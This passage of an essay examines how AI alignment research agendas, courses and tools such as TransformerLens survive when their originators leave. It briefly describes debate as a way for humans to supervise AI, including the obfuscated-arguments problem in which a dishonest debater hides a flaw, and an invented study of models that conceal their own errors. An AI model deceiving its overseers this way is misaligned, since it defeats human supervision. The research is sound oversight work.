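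A change of leader is therefore a good moment for a review, but a deputy who has spent three years on the agenda is hardly new to it, so someone outside the team should make the decision. The reviewer also needs to guard against the opposite error, which Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester describe in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* as abandoning a promising project too early. Theoretical work is especially exposed to this error because it can go a long time without a result.

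A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Before the next round of funding, the team writes down what it expects to find and what result would count as failure.
2. A reviewer who neither originated the agenda nor depends on it for a salary tightens the wording, and can reject a condition that the team could never fail.
3. Both agree on a date, and on what would justify a single extension.
4. On that date the reviewer decides, and publishes the reasons.

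It should also be safe to fail. Simonson and Staw (1992) proposed that people would withdraw more readily if doing so did not reflect on their ability. A funder could promise the staff six months' pay whatever the reviewer decides.

Lind's six-month limit on her search was most of a good condition. A reviewer would have asked her how far a pattern had to outperform simple questioning, on how many models, and what she would do if hiding appeared and then vanished. A condition for CLR might be to name, by the end of 2027, one intervention that three informed sceptics agree is more likely to reduce suffering than to increase it.

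Christiano wrote in 2026 that if the Alignment Research Center's current bet fails, there is a significant probability that the team will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is specific and falsifiable. The likely time for a review is therefore 2027. To turn this forecast into a stopping condition, he would still have to say which result would count as failure and who, other than himself, would judge it.

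## Writing the agenda down

Once a reviewer has decided that an agenda should continue, a successor needs to know why the work matters, what to do next and what not to try again. Most agendas are already written down in some form. The Alignment Research Center has explained its agenda in successive posts, and ARIA, a British government research funder, publishes a thesis for each programme. But authors usually write such documents for funders and recruits, who want to know why the work matters.

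### What a stranger would need

Lind's plan was complete as an agenda, but it left her successor stuck at the first surprise. A fuller write-up would have six parts.

1. **The problem in a form that someone could test.** A testable version of Lind's worry is that a trained model denies at least a fifth of its own errors, although it can spot the same errors in another model's work. Without the second condition, a model that simply can't see its errors would look as if it were hiding them.
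2. **Why this approach.** If somebody later finds a way to catch skilled hiding, Lind's successor will know that her reason for studying its first, clumsy appearance no longer holds.
3. **How the subproblems depend on one another.** Her search for a pattern inside the network needs a single point at which hiding begins, but testing whether direct questions expose a mistake does not. When hiding appears, vanishes and returns, her successor can see which half of the plan is in trouble.
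4. **Failed attempts and why they failed.** "Arithmetic didn't work" would put people off arithmetic for good. "On arithmetic we couldn't tell honest mistakes from concealment" tells them when to try it again.
5. **What would change the author's mind.** This includes the condition for stopping, but also smaller changes, such as a result that would make Lind give up coding tasks for some other kind.
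6. **The next three projects, in order, with the reasons for the order.** A single project is only an instruction. Three ranked projects show how Lind chooses, and her successor will have to choose the fourth alone.

Failed attempts tend to be the worst-documented part of a published agenda. When MIRI cut back its machine-learning agenda, it did not tell readers which ideas Taylor and LaVictoire had tried. Yet failed attempts can take up most of the time spent on research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and their public record lists 82 improvements. But two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

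### When to write it, and who should

The notice period is the worst time to write the agenda down, because an originator who has resigned is busy and may be angry. An originator who dies has no notice period. People also forget small failures quickly, so failures belong in a running log. A year after giving up on arithmetic, Lind might remember only that it had failed. The full write-up can wait until the agenda has its first results and a second researcher is about to join, because the plan changes too fast before then and the new researcher will need the write-up.

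The likely successor, rather than the originator, should write the first draft, because drafting tests what that person has understood. The successor works from the papers, the code and the log, without interviewing the originator, who then corrects the draft. Each correction shows something that the successor had misunderstood or that nobody had written down. In a harder test, someone from outside the team reads the finished document and ranks five possible next projects, while the originator ranks the same five separately. If the two rankings differ widely, the document probably hasn't conveyed how the originator chooses projects, although the outsider may have noticed something the originator missed.

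Olah and Carter's warning that non-experts can't write a good explanation still applies, so the originator will have to rewrite the parts that the successor understood least. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, could help by assembling a log of failures from old code and messages. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). But a busy team that also has the agent write the draft will learn nothing about how well the successor understands the agenda.

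As an invented example, suppose the successor spends three weeks on the draft, the originator one week on corrections, and the team another week and a half over the year on the log and revisions. The total is five and a half person-weeks, or about 3% of a working year for a team of four. Suppose also that, if the originator leaves, the write-up saves each of the other three people two months of rediscovery, or about 26 person-weeks in all. The write-up is then worth the time if there is at least a one-in-five chance that the originator will leave while it is still current. New recruits would use it too, which lowers that threshold, but the originator's week is worth more to the team than anyone else's, which raises it.

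### What the laser builders could not learn from paper

Even an excellent write-up may leave out something essential. The classic evidence comes from physics and concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. It was small and cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the ability to build it reached Britain.

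The sociologist Harry Collins began in the summer of 1971 by asking each laboratory building the laser to name others, and found seven in Britain. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five in North America involved in passing on the technique. The laser suited his question because a builder could easily tell whether it worked.

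Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the 12 links he mapped, someone moved between laboratories for a longer period. Talking to a well-informed person was not enough unless that person had built the laser. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

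Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that you have done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also knew things without realising that they mattered. For example, the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, Collins told Physics Today. But a builder working only from the circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show distances, would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working.

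Instructions could also be misleadingly exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins thought that if the British laboratories had shared what they had learned, they could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

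Collins warned that the laser probably suited his argument unusually well. It was so new that nobody had learned the tricks as a student, and much of the skill lay in arranging physical parts. He also could not rule out that somebody might build one from papers alone. Later papers gave more detail, including scale drawings and part numbers, but an American team following one of them still telephoned its authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar problem with Russian measurements of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses. Western laboratories first repeated the measurements in 1999, some 20 years later, and Collins blames tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

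Alignment researchers have one advantage over the laser builders. Lind's successor can copy her code and saved models exactly, including any features that nobody knew were important. But a successor who has misunderstood an alignment agenda could publish for two years before anybody noticed, whereas the laser builders knew when they had failed. The successor should therefore use the write-up to reproduce one old result and choose one new problem while the originator is still there to correct mistakes.

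### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving has continued the research line known as debate at four employers over eight years, while other people have picked up parts of it from his papers. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems on questions they could not answer themselves. Two systems take turns making short statements in defence of different answers. A human judge then decides which was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. The authors hoped that lying would lose, because an opponent has to expose only one false step.

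Debate could let a judge settle a dispute that is far too large to check in full. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, ending in a million facts. The opponent disputes one claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path down and checks one fact. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger.

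The 2018 paper also included a small experiment. A program given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano kept testing debate, with people standing in for the AI systems. They reported a serious weakness in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can present an argument of, say, 1,000 steps that contains a mistake neither side can find. The honest debater can reply only that there must be an error somewhere. The judge can't accept this as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long argument that was true.

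Irving later worked on the theory of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras at DeepMind. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation. Their *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave rules that let the honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with far more. The honest debater still needed an argument it could construct and defend step by step, so obfuscation remained a problem.

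Irving was at AISI by the time the three published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version of debate, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being right. The prover then picks a step whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without knowing which step is wrong. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. However, the same estimates would undermine a correct argument of that length. The paper's guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates change slightly, and it is unclear how many important arguments are like that.

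Irving or Christiano co-wrote all of these papers. Other groups did much more of the experimental work. Irving and Amanda Askell had invited it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which explained how to test debate with human debaters before AI systems were good enough to debate. Julian Michael and colleagues ran such a test at New York University for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges who had not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

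This pattern is the opposite of what the laser study might suggest, which is that theory would spread on paper and experiments would stay with the people who knew how to run them. One explanation is that Irving and Askell had told outsiders which experiments to do in their 2019 paper, while nobody had written down how to choose the next theorem. But language models had also become capable enough to debate by then, and few alignment researchers know much complexity theory. Either fact could explain the pattern even if the paper had made no difference.

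Debate work at Google DeepMind also continued after Irving left, at least briefly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues published a large comparison of debate with other methods in July 2024, about seven months later. That is too soon to show whether the team would keep choosing its own problems.

AISI now faces the same test. When Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving, he named no successor and invited experienced research directors to apply for his job. Two of AISI's alignment researchers, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined the founding team of his new nonprofit, Resolution, which they first announced as Sequent. Irving is its cofounder and chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours. It is unclear who leads what remains of the debate work at AISI, and several of the people best placed to lead it have left. AISI can also support the work through its £30 million Alignment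 Project, which funds outside researchers.

Debate is one of several approaches that Resolution is pursuing. The founders point out that debate is useless if honesty wins in theory but practical training never reaches that outcome. They hope that Timaeus's mathematics of learning will show when training does reach it, which is a new problem that Irving and his new colleagues have chosen to work on.

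The verdict is "moved with the originator". Irving took the theory to DeepMind and then to AISI, and after each move he and his collaborators produced the next results. The outside experiments show that other researchers can use the idea, but the theory has never gone long without one of its originators working on it. AISI's part could still be judged "continued" if its staff are choosing and solving new debate problems in 2028.

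### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI's agent foundations agenda passed to new leaders years before MIRI stopped hosting it. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set it out in 2014, drawing on problems that Yudkowsky had long been posing. They wanted to know what good reasoning would look like for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories treat a decision-maker as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, but a real AI is part of its environment. It is smaller than the world it has to model, and events in that world can change it. If it can predict its own choice, asking "what if I chose differently?" means reasoning from a premise it knows to be false.

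Scott Garrabrant reorganised the agenda in 2017, as MIRI recounted in its review of that year. The new version had four parts:

- decision theory;
- embedded world-models, about how a machine can represent a world larger than itself;
- robust delegation, about how it can trust a successor or a more capable helper;
- subsystem alignment, about stopping its own parts from working against it.

Garrabrant and Abram Demski then explained all four as aspects of a single problem in *Embedded Agency* (2018), an illustrated introduction for readers new to the field. It is a good example of a draft by successors, since neither had written the 2014 agenda and explaining it in their own way gave it a clearer structure. Subsystem alignment was also a new category.

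Joining the work remained difficult. For agent foundations, MIRI had required an "extremely close fit" between each recruit's research taste and its own. It found its newer, more experimental projects easier to staff because they seemed to "give out [their] own guideposts". From early 2017 MIRI also stopped publishing many of its results, so outsiders could read a clear account of the problems but not a full record of the attempts to solve them.

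The originators eventually stopped believing that technical alignment could avert disaster in time. By January 2024, when MIRI announced its shift towards policy, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI and have humans with enhanced intelligence work on alignment later. The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024.

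Several researchers carried on the work. Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI had hired in 2017, developed condensation, a theory of how minds form concepts, and Demski published an explanation of it in November 2025. Vanessa Kosoy, whose earlier results MIRI had counted as progress on the agenda, now runs a small research group. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), on how well a machine can learn to act in a world it cannot model exactly. In 2026 Resolution's founders listed agent foundations among the areas they hoped to work on or support elsewhere.

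The verdict is "continued", but the evidence is thin. Soares handed leadership of MIRI to Malo Bourgon in October 2023, so work from November 2025 just passes the two-year test, and by then Garrabrant, Demski and others had been choosing problems for years. The weak point is funding for researchers' time. Demski was asking for donations on Patreon in late 2024. Kosoy's funding looks more secure, but her programme has its own name and methods and could reasonably count as a separate agenda. If it does, and the others fail to find steady funding, the verdict will become "stopped".

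### Can AI agents restart a line from documents?

AI agents can read a whole research line in an afternoon, but to continue it from the papers, the code and the log of failures, they would also have to choose good problems. METR tested a similar skill in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

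Designing a useful evaluation is much like choosing the next project in an alignment agenda, since both require judging what is worth finding out. The result is still indirect evidence, and METR's staff know their subject unusually well, so a capable human newcomer might have disappointed them too.

AI agents do much better when someone has already specified the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

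A research plan includes many such tasks. If Lind's plan had six experiments of four to eight hours each, and the chances of success were independent, an agent would complete all six at the first attempt about once in 540 tries (0.35⁶). Three attempts at each would raise the chance to about 15%. But somebody has to recognise which attempts failed, and TechRadar notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that people must correct.

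The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to a real restart, because agents took over a documented line of work from its human contributors. METR gave six models a recent record-holding program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that the best two made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. The agents were better value than people only on budgets below a threshold of at most about $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Two older models seemed to make progress until careful checks showed their gains were random noise. The speedrun's timed runs can expose that kind of mistake, but most alignment agendas have no comparable test.

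These limits may not last, because newer models have already replaced the ones in that test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic found that AI had helped the company make about two years of progress in one. People were still in control and used the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from the research group Epoch AI.

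Mathematical agendas may be easier to restart, at least in part. Sequent's founders cite an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible. If Irving's successors at AISI can state an open question about debate as precisely as that conjecture, they can give it to an AI agent today. Much of agent foundations is still a search for the right definitions, so it has fewer questions precise enough to hand over.

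Agents can attempt any problem that the originator has stated precisely enough for a machine to check solutions, even after the originator has gone, so such problems now belong in the write-up. For now, the cheapest way to keep an agenda going may be to pay one person who understands it to choose the problems and judge the answers, with a budget for agents to do much of the rest.

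## Publishing open problems, courses and shared code

A write-up mainly helps a successor the team has already found. Published problems, courses and code can reach people the originator has never met, and one of them may become the successor. A student can take a problem from a list without asking permission. Beginners can learn from a course instead of from the originator. A software library attracts users, and some of them start fixing it.

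### What a newcomer needs

A published problem needs a difficulty rating, a starting point and a test of success. The rating stops a beginner from spending a year on a problem too hard even for an expert. The starting point, such as a working script, saves weeks of rebuilding what the team already has. The test matters most after the originator leaves, because without one the solver has to find someone else who can judge the answer.

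Lind could turn her successor's odd result into such a problem by asking whether the dip in hiding at step 12,000 depends on which errors she planted. A stranger could do little with the broader question, "Why does hiding vanish at step 12,000?" The narrower one would take about two weeks for someone who has trained a small model before. The solver would use Lind's training script to train five new models, each with a different set of planted errors. If the dip returns near step 12,000 in at least four, her choice of errors probably didn't cause it. If it returns in one or none, her choice probably did. Two or three would leave the question open.

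A course needs exercises with solutions, so that students can check their work without an expert, and an owner who replaces outdated material. Code needs documentation, as well as tests that immediately show newcomers whether a change has broken something. It also needs a second maintainer who can approve changes, because otherwise contributions pile up when the first is busy.

### Nanda's 200 problems

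Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how to reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda wrote mainly for people new to the field and rated each problem from A to D. He guessed that a beginner with the basic skills could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, and a B problem in several weeks or more. A C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship, and a D problem was a rough idea that the reader would have to turn into a project. For each of the nine categories, Nanda also explained why he cared about it, gave practical tips and linked to tools.

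The best entries had everything a newcomer needs. One A-rated problem concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already traced the parts of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that lead it to answer "Mary". The task is to find out whether the same parts do this in another family of models, and the entry says that Redwood Research's code needs almost no changes. Somebody did the work and posted a write-up. At the other extreme, a D-rated entry reads "Explore the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis", with no hint of where to start or when to stop.

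Volunteers built tools for tracking progress on the problems. Jay Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could record finished work or sign up for a problem. Bailey wrote in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* that it would help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Another volunteer, Kunvar, turned the spreadsheet into a searchable table called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A separate paper from 2025 has the same title.

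The only count of progress seems to be in a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). In July 2023, the trackers listed existing work on 12 problems. By January 2025 they listed 29, and the question resolved at 14% of 200. The pace had fallen from nearly two problems a month to one. The percentage also overstates progress, because Kunvar's table has 339 entries, and 29 is under 9% of them. "Existing work" can mean a partial answer or a weekend hackathon project.

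However, the trackers miss work that nobody reported. One of the listed problems is to find an interesting pattern in how a model handles computer code and reverse-engineer it. Bailey's spreadsheet shows no work on this problem, but Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak did almost the same thing when they traced how a small model completes the notes that Python programmers write inside their functions. So more than 29 problems have had some work done on them, though nobody knows how many more.

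The spreadsheet gives a better idea of which problems people chose. It lists work on at least five of the seven beginner problems about algorithms, such as sorting a list or picking the larger of two numbers, but no finished work on any of the 23 problems about toy language models, which are tiny models trained on ordinary text. A student who trains a network to sort lists already knows what sorting is, and can fairly easily check an explanation of how the network does it. Nanda had warned that the algorithmic problems were easier partly because they had clear right answers, and that they were probably less useful. But newcomers may simply have followed the ratings, since all seven are As and most of the toy-model problems are Bs.

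Nobody seems to have counted who did the work, and most people who signed up in the spreadsheet gave only a name and a personal email address. One wanted a topic for a bachelor's thesis. Another chose to study how models close brackets in code as a project for a BlueDot Impact course, but the spreadsheet lists no result. A few of the finished entries are research papers.

The list went out of date within two years. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which he by then considered among the more interesting areas. These are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. Apollo Research, a nonprofit whose interpretability team published its own project ideas at about this time, also judged that many of Nanda's no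 longer reflected the frontier. Nanda had hoped to write a second version one day. People were still signing up for the original problems in April and May 2025. An expiry year on each problem, after which readers should treat it as an exercise, would have warned them sooner.

As a maintained guide to what is worth doing, the list has "stopped", although its easier problems are still good practice.

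### A list by 29 authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors, including Nanda, from 19 companies, universities and nonprofits. They posted it in January, and a journal published it in September.

The paper groups the problems by subject and doesn't use an A-to-D scale. The first part covers methods and divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The second part covers uses, such as monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning or predicting what it will do in new situations. The third covers policy and the field's social and philosophical problems.

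The two lists suit readers at different stages. A beginner can start on one of Nanda's A problems right away. Sharkey and colleagues complain that current ways of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations. That problem is much harder to start on, because the reader must first find a question small enough to answer. But someone choosing a team's next two years of work needs to know about the weak foundations, and would learn little about them from a problem about sorting lists.

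A paper by 29 people also depends less on any one person's taste. Nanda had marked the problems that excited him and said this was purely a matter of personal taste. If he had left the field in 2023, nobody could have revised those marks with the same authority. But none of the 29 has an obvious duty to update a journal article, and there seems to be no public record of which of its problems people have taken up.

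Apollo's list falls in between. It names the person who suggested each idea and invites readers to get in touch, so a newcomer who gets stuck knows whom to ask. It also includes older goals, such as describing every feature in AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. Apollo's staff presented this as a way to finish a project that Olah and others had begun years earlier.

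An originator who expects to leave should probably publish both a list of rated problems, to bring in recruits, and a reasoned map, to help whoever has to choose the next problems. Preferably, the originator would write the map with people from other organisations.

### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

AGI Safety Fundamentals began as an attempt to fix a struggling reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the AI safety papers being discussed and didn't return, while experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student who had worked on safety at DeepMind, offered to put together a curriculum. Dewi Erwan helped turn it into a programme.

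In the first round, from January to March 2021, Ngo and another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, each taught a group of five for seven weeks. The students were leaders of local AI safety groups, who could then teach the course themselves. Ngo heavily revised the curriculum afterwards. The most recent round as of October 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, so most participants could finish the course without speaking to Ngo.

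In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls starting to run the course in 2021 while planning to continue with research, but demand soon made running it a full-time job. Bernardi and others founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant.

Ngo kept control of the content for longer. *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* lists him as both compiler and maintainer of the version that BlueDot replaced for 2023. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, which announced the next round, still credits him with designing the content, although he was by then working on governance at OpenAI. So for about two years, the team running the course relied on an outsider to decide what it taught. If Ngo had lost interest in 2022, the facilitators could have kept teaching the old readings, but somebody would have had to learn how to choose new ones.

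BlueDot Impact now designs its own courses. It reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, though the later figures include other subjects, such as AI governance and biosecurity. It has raised $71 million and employs about 20 people.

The purpose has changed along with the scale. Ngo's curriculum offered a general understanding of the alignment problem and of some of the main research directions. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* describes the organisation's mission as building a workforce, and BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes and makes grants. It is unclear how much of Ngo's reading list survives, but some of the framework common in alignment courses is still in use elsewhere. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading group run by students at MIT, has one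 session on outer alignment (whether the goal that developers train for is the one they intended) and another on inner alignment (whether the trained model adopts that goal).

The course itself probably counts as "continued", because it has an owner, staff and money, and new people choose what to teach. This is uncertain because two years must have passed since Ngo stopped working on it, and it is unclear when that was. The course surveys many agendas, so its survival is little evidence about whether any one of them will last.

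### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

A course can pass on more of the practical skills an agenda requires if it teaches people to do the work as well as discuss it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran an intensive programming course called the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp in January 2022 and again that summer. Callum McDougall, who commented on Nanda's list of problems, later created ARENA, a longer course in London that drew on Redwood's material.

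ARENA's students build a small language model from scratch, then use Nanda's TransformerLens library to investigate how such models work. The exercises come with tests and worked solutions, so people can also do them alone. In 2024 ARENA added a chapter on evaluations, which developers and governments use to check what a model can do and whether it behaves safely.

Redwood's bootcamp has ended, but ARENA still teaches some of its material, and the people who run ARENA add subjects of their own. ARENA therefore probably counts as another "continued" case, again as a course. It teaches skills that would be useful in many agendas, including ones that Redwood never pursued.

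### TransformerLens and its four maintainers

Nanda wrote TransformerLens to make interpretability experiments quick to start. The library loads a language model, records the activity of its internal parts and lets the researcher alter that activity to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher can run the model on a sentence about Mary, copy the activity of one part into a run on a sentence about Susan, and see whether the answer switches from Susan to Mary. If it does, that part probably helps carry the name.

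Joseph Bloom, who also wrote SAELens, a related library for sparse autoencoders, took over the library from Nanda. The next handover is better documented. Bryce Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he and Bloom were chatting at the end of March 2024 when Bloom asked whether he might like to become the maintainer. Meyer was a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience who had become more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months. He began part-time in April.

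When he took over, many changes offered by outsiders had been waiting a long time for a reply. Within a month he had dealt with all of them, accepting about 30 from around 20 contributors. He published a test coverage report and asked for volunteers to fill the gaps. He also fixed the documentation, which had sometimes described features that users could not yet install. Because he was an engineer and not a researcher, he spoke to about a dozen users to find out what they needed.

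The next successor, Jonah Larson, also came through a personal connection. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that Meyer, a former colleague, had introduced Larson to the library. Larson followed Meyer's work on version 3.0 from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn and took over in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer kept answering questions while Larson finished the release, which came out on 17 April.

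Larson therefore had several months of practice before taking charge, while Meyer had only days. Larson also inherited a plan from Meyer, who had written in 2024 that missing models were among users' most common complaints. Earlier versions of the library contained a rewritten copy of every type of model, so adding a new type took a lot of work and could introduce bugs. Meyer listed three possible solutions, including a general wrapper around the standard versions that the company Hugging Face distributes. He thought it very likely that none of the three would be the answer.

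Version 3.0 is such a wrapper. It uses an adapter for each type of model to locate the standard parts, then offers the same controls for all of them. It supports 48 types, up from about two dozen in version 2.0. Larson is also building a tool in which Claude drafts new adapters, which could make the library less dependent on its maintainer.

Meyer's rules also outlasted his time in charge. He had promised that updates would not break users' code until the next major version, and had named two features that version 3.0 would drop. Larson dropped them and kept most old code working through a compatibility layer. The library used to simplify a model's internal numbers when loading it, but version 3.0 does this only if the user turns on a compatibility setting. A successor who repeats an old experiment without knowing this could get different internal measurements from the same model and waste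 days looking for a mistake.

The library counts as "continued" because Nanda had handed over its maintenance by April 2024, and two years later people he had not appointed released a new design that they had chosen themselves. Funding is a weak point. Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year, but neither he nor Larson explained in their announcements who pays for the maintainer's time. Another weak point is that the library still has only one primary maintainer.

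### How often abandoned software finds a new maintainer

TransformerLens did better than most software that loses its main developers. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed projects that had a short or incomplete history or were not really software, which left 1,932.

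The researchers estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. They used an algorithm to identify who knew each file best, based on who had created it and how often each person had changed it. The key developers were the smallest group who together were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

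A project counted as abandoned when every key developer had stopped contributing for at least a year. This happened to 315 projects (16%). Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person later did enough work to become a key developer. In 86% of the surviving projects, one such person was enough.

About 64% of the surviving projects found their new developer within a year. This implies that a project that had found nobody by then had only about a one-in-five chance of being rescued during the study. In just over half of the survivors, all the new key developers had contributed to the project before the last key developer left. Newcomers helped to save the other 48%.

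Avelino and colleagues also emailed the rescuers, and 33 replied. Just over half said they had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. They most often mentioned friendly and active owners as a help. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the owners had disappeared. A team can quickly remove the second obstacle by giving a trusted user permission in advance.

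Some of the departures may have been long breaks. The one-year rule would have wrongly counted 18% of key developers as gone at some point, though they later returned. *Myth* (2024), which disputes how much harm losing core developers does, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers left for at least a year. Between 35% and 55% of developers who abandoned a project eventually came back.

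The 41% figure is probably too high for alignment code. The sample contained only popular projects, and a library with thousands of users has far more people who might take it over than the scripts behind Lind's experiments. TransformerLens had unusually many users for an alignment tool, yet both of its publicly documented handovers went through personal contacts. Bloom asked Meyer to take over, and Larson was a former colleague whom Meyer had introduced to the library.

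TransformerLens has changed primary maintainer three times, and planned handovers may have made a large difference to its survival. If each change had instead been an abandonment with the study's 41% chance of rescue, and the chances were independent, the project would have had about a 7% chance of surviving all three (0.41³). The comparison is not strict, because a planned handover would never appear in the study as an abandonment. But a maintainer who is thinking of leaving can avoid relying on a rescue by finding a successor first.

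### Do problems, courses and code pass on a direction?

One could object that open problems, courses and shared code spread the agenda's method but not its direction. People learn how to study the inside of a network, but not which networks to study or why. Meyer maintained TransformerLens well without being a researcher, which suggests that the library does not need anyone who shares Nanda's view of what matters. When Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks in late 2025, the library remained useful both to people who still had that goal and to people who had never had it.

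Nanda's list allows a small test of the objection because, besides its specific problems, it has several entries that invite readers to choose their own. Bailey's spreadsheet shows no finished work for any of the four such entries in the first three categories, but plenty for specific problems in two of those categories. That fits the objection, because newcomers did the problems Nanda had chosen but did not choose new ones. The evidence is weak, though, because somebody who invents a problem has little reason to report it to Nanda's list, as the case of Heimersheim and Janiak shows.

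The later work of TransformerLens users is more encouraging. The library's documentation has a gallery of eight early pieces of research that used it, three of them without Nanda as an author. Within about two years, five of the gallery's researchers besides Nanda were helping to set the field's priorities as co-authors of the 2025 list of open problems: Stella Biderman, Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Heimersheim. Bloom was also a co-author.

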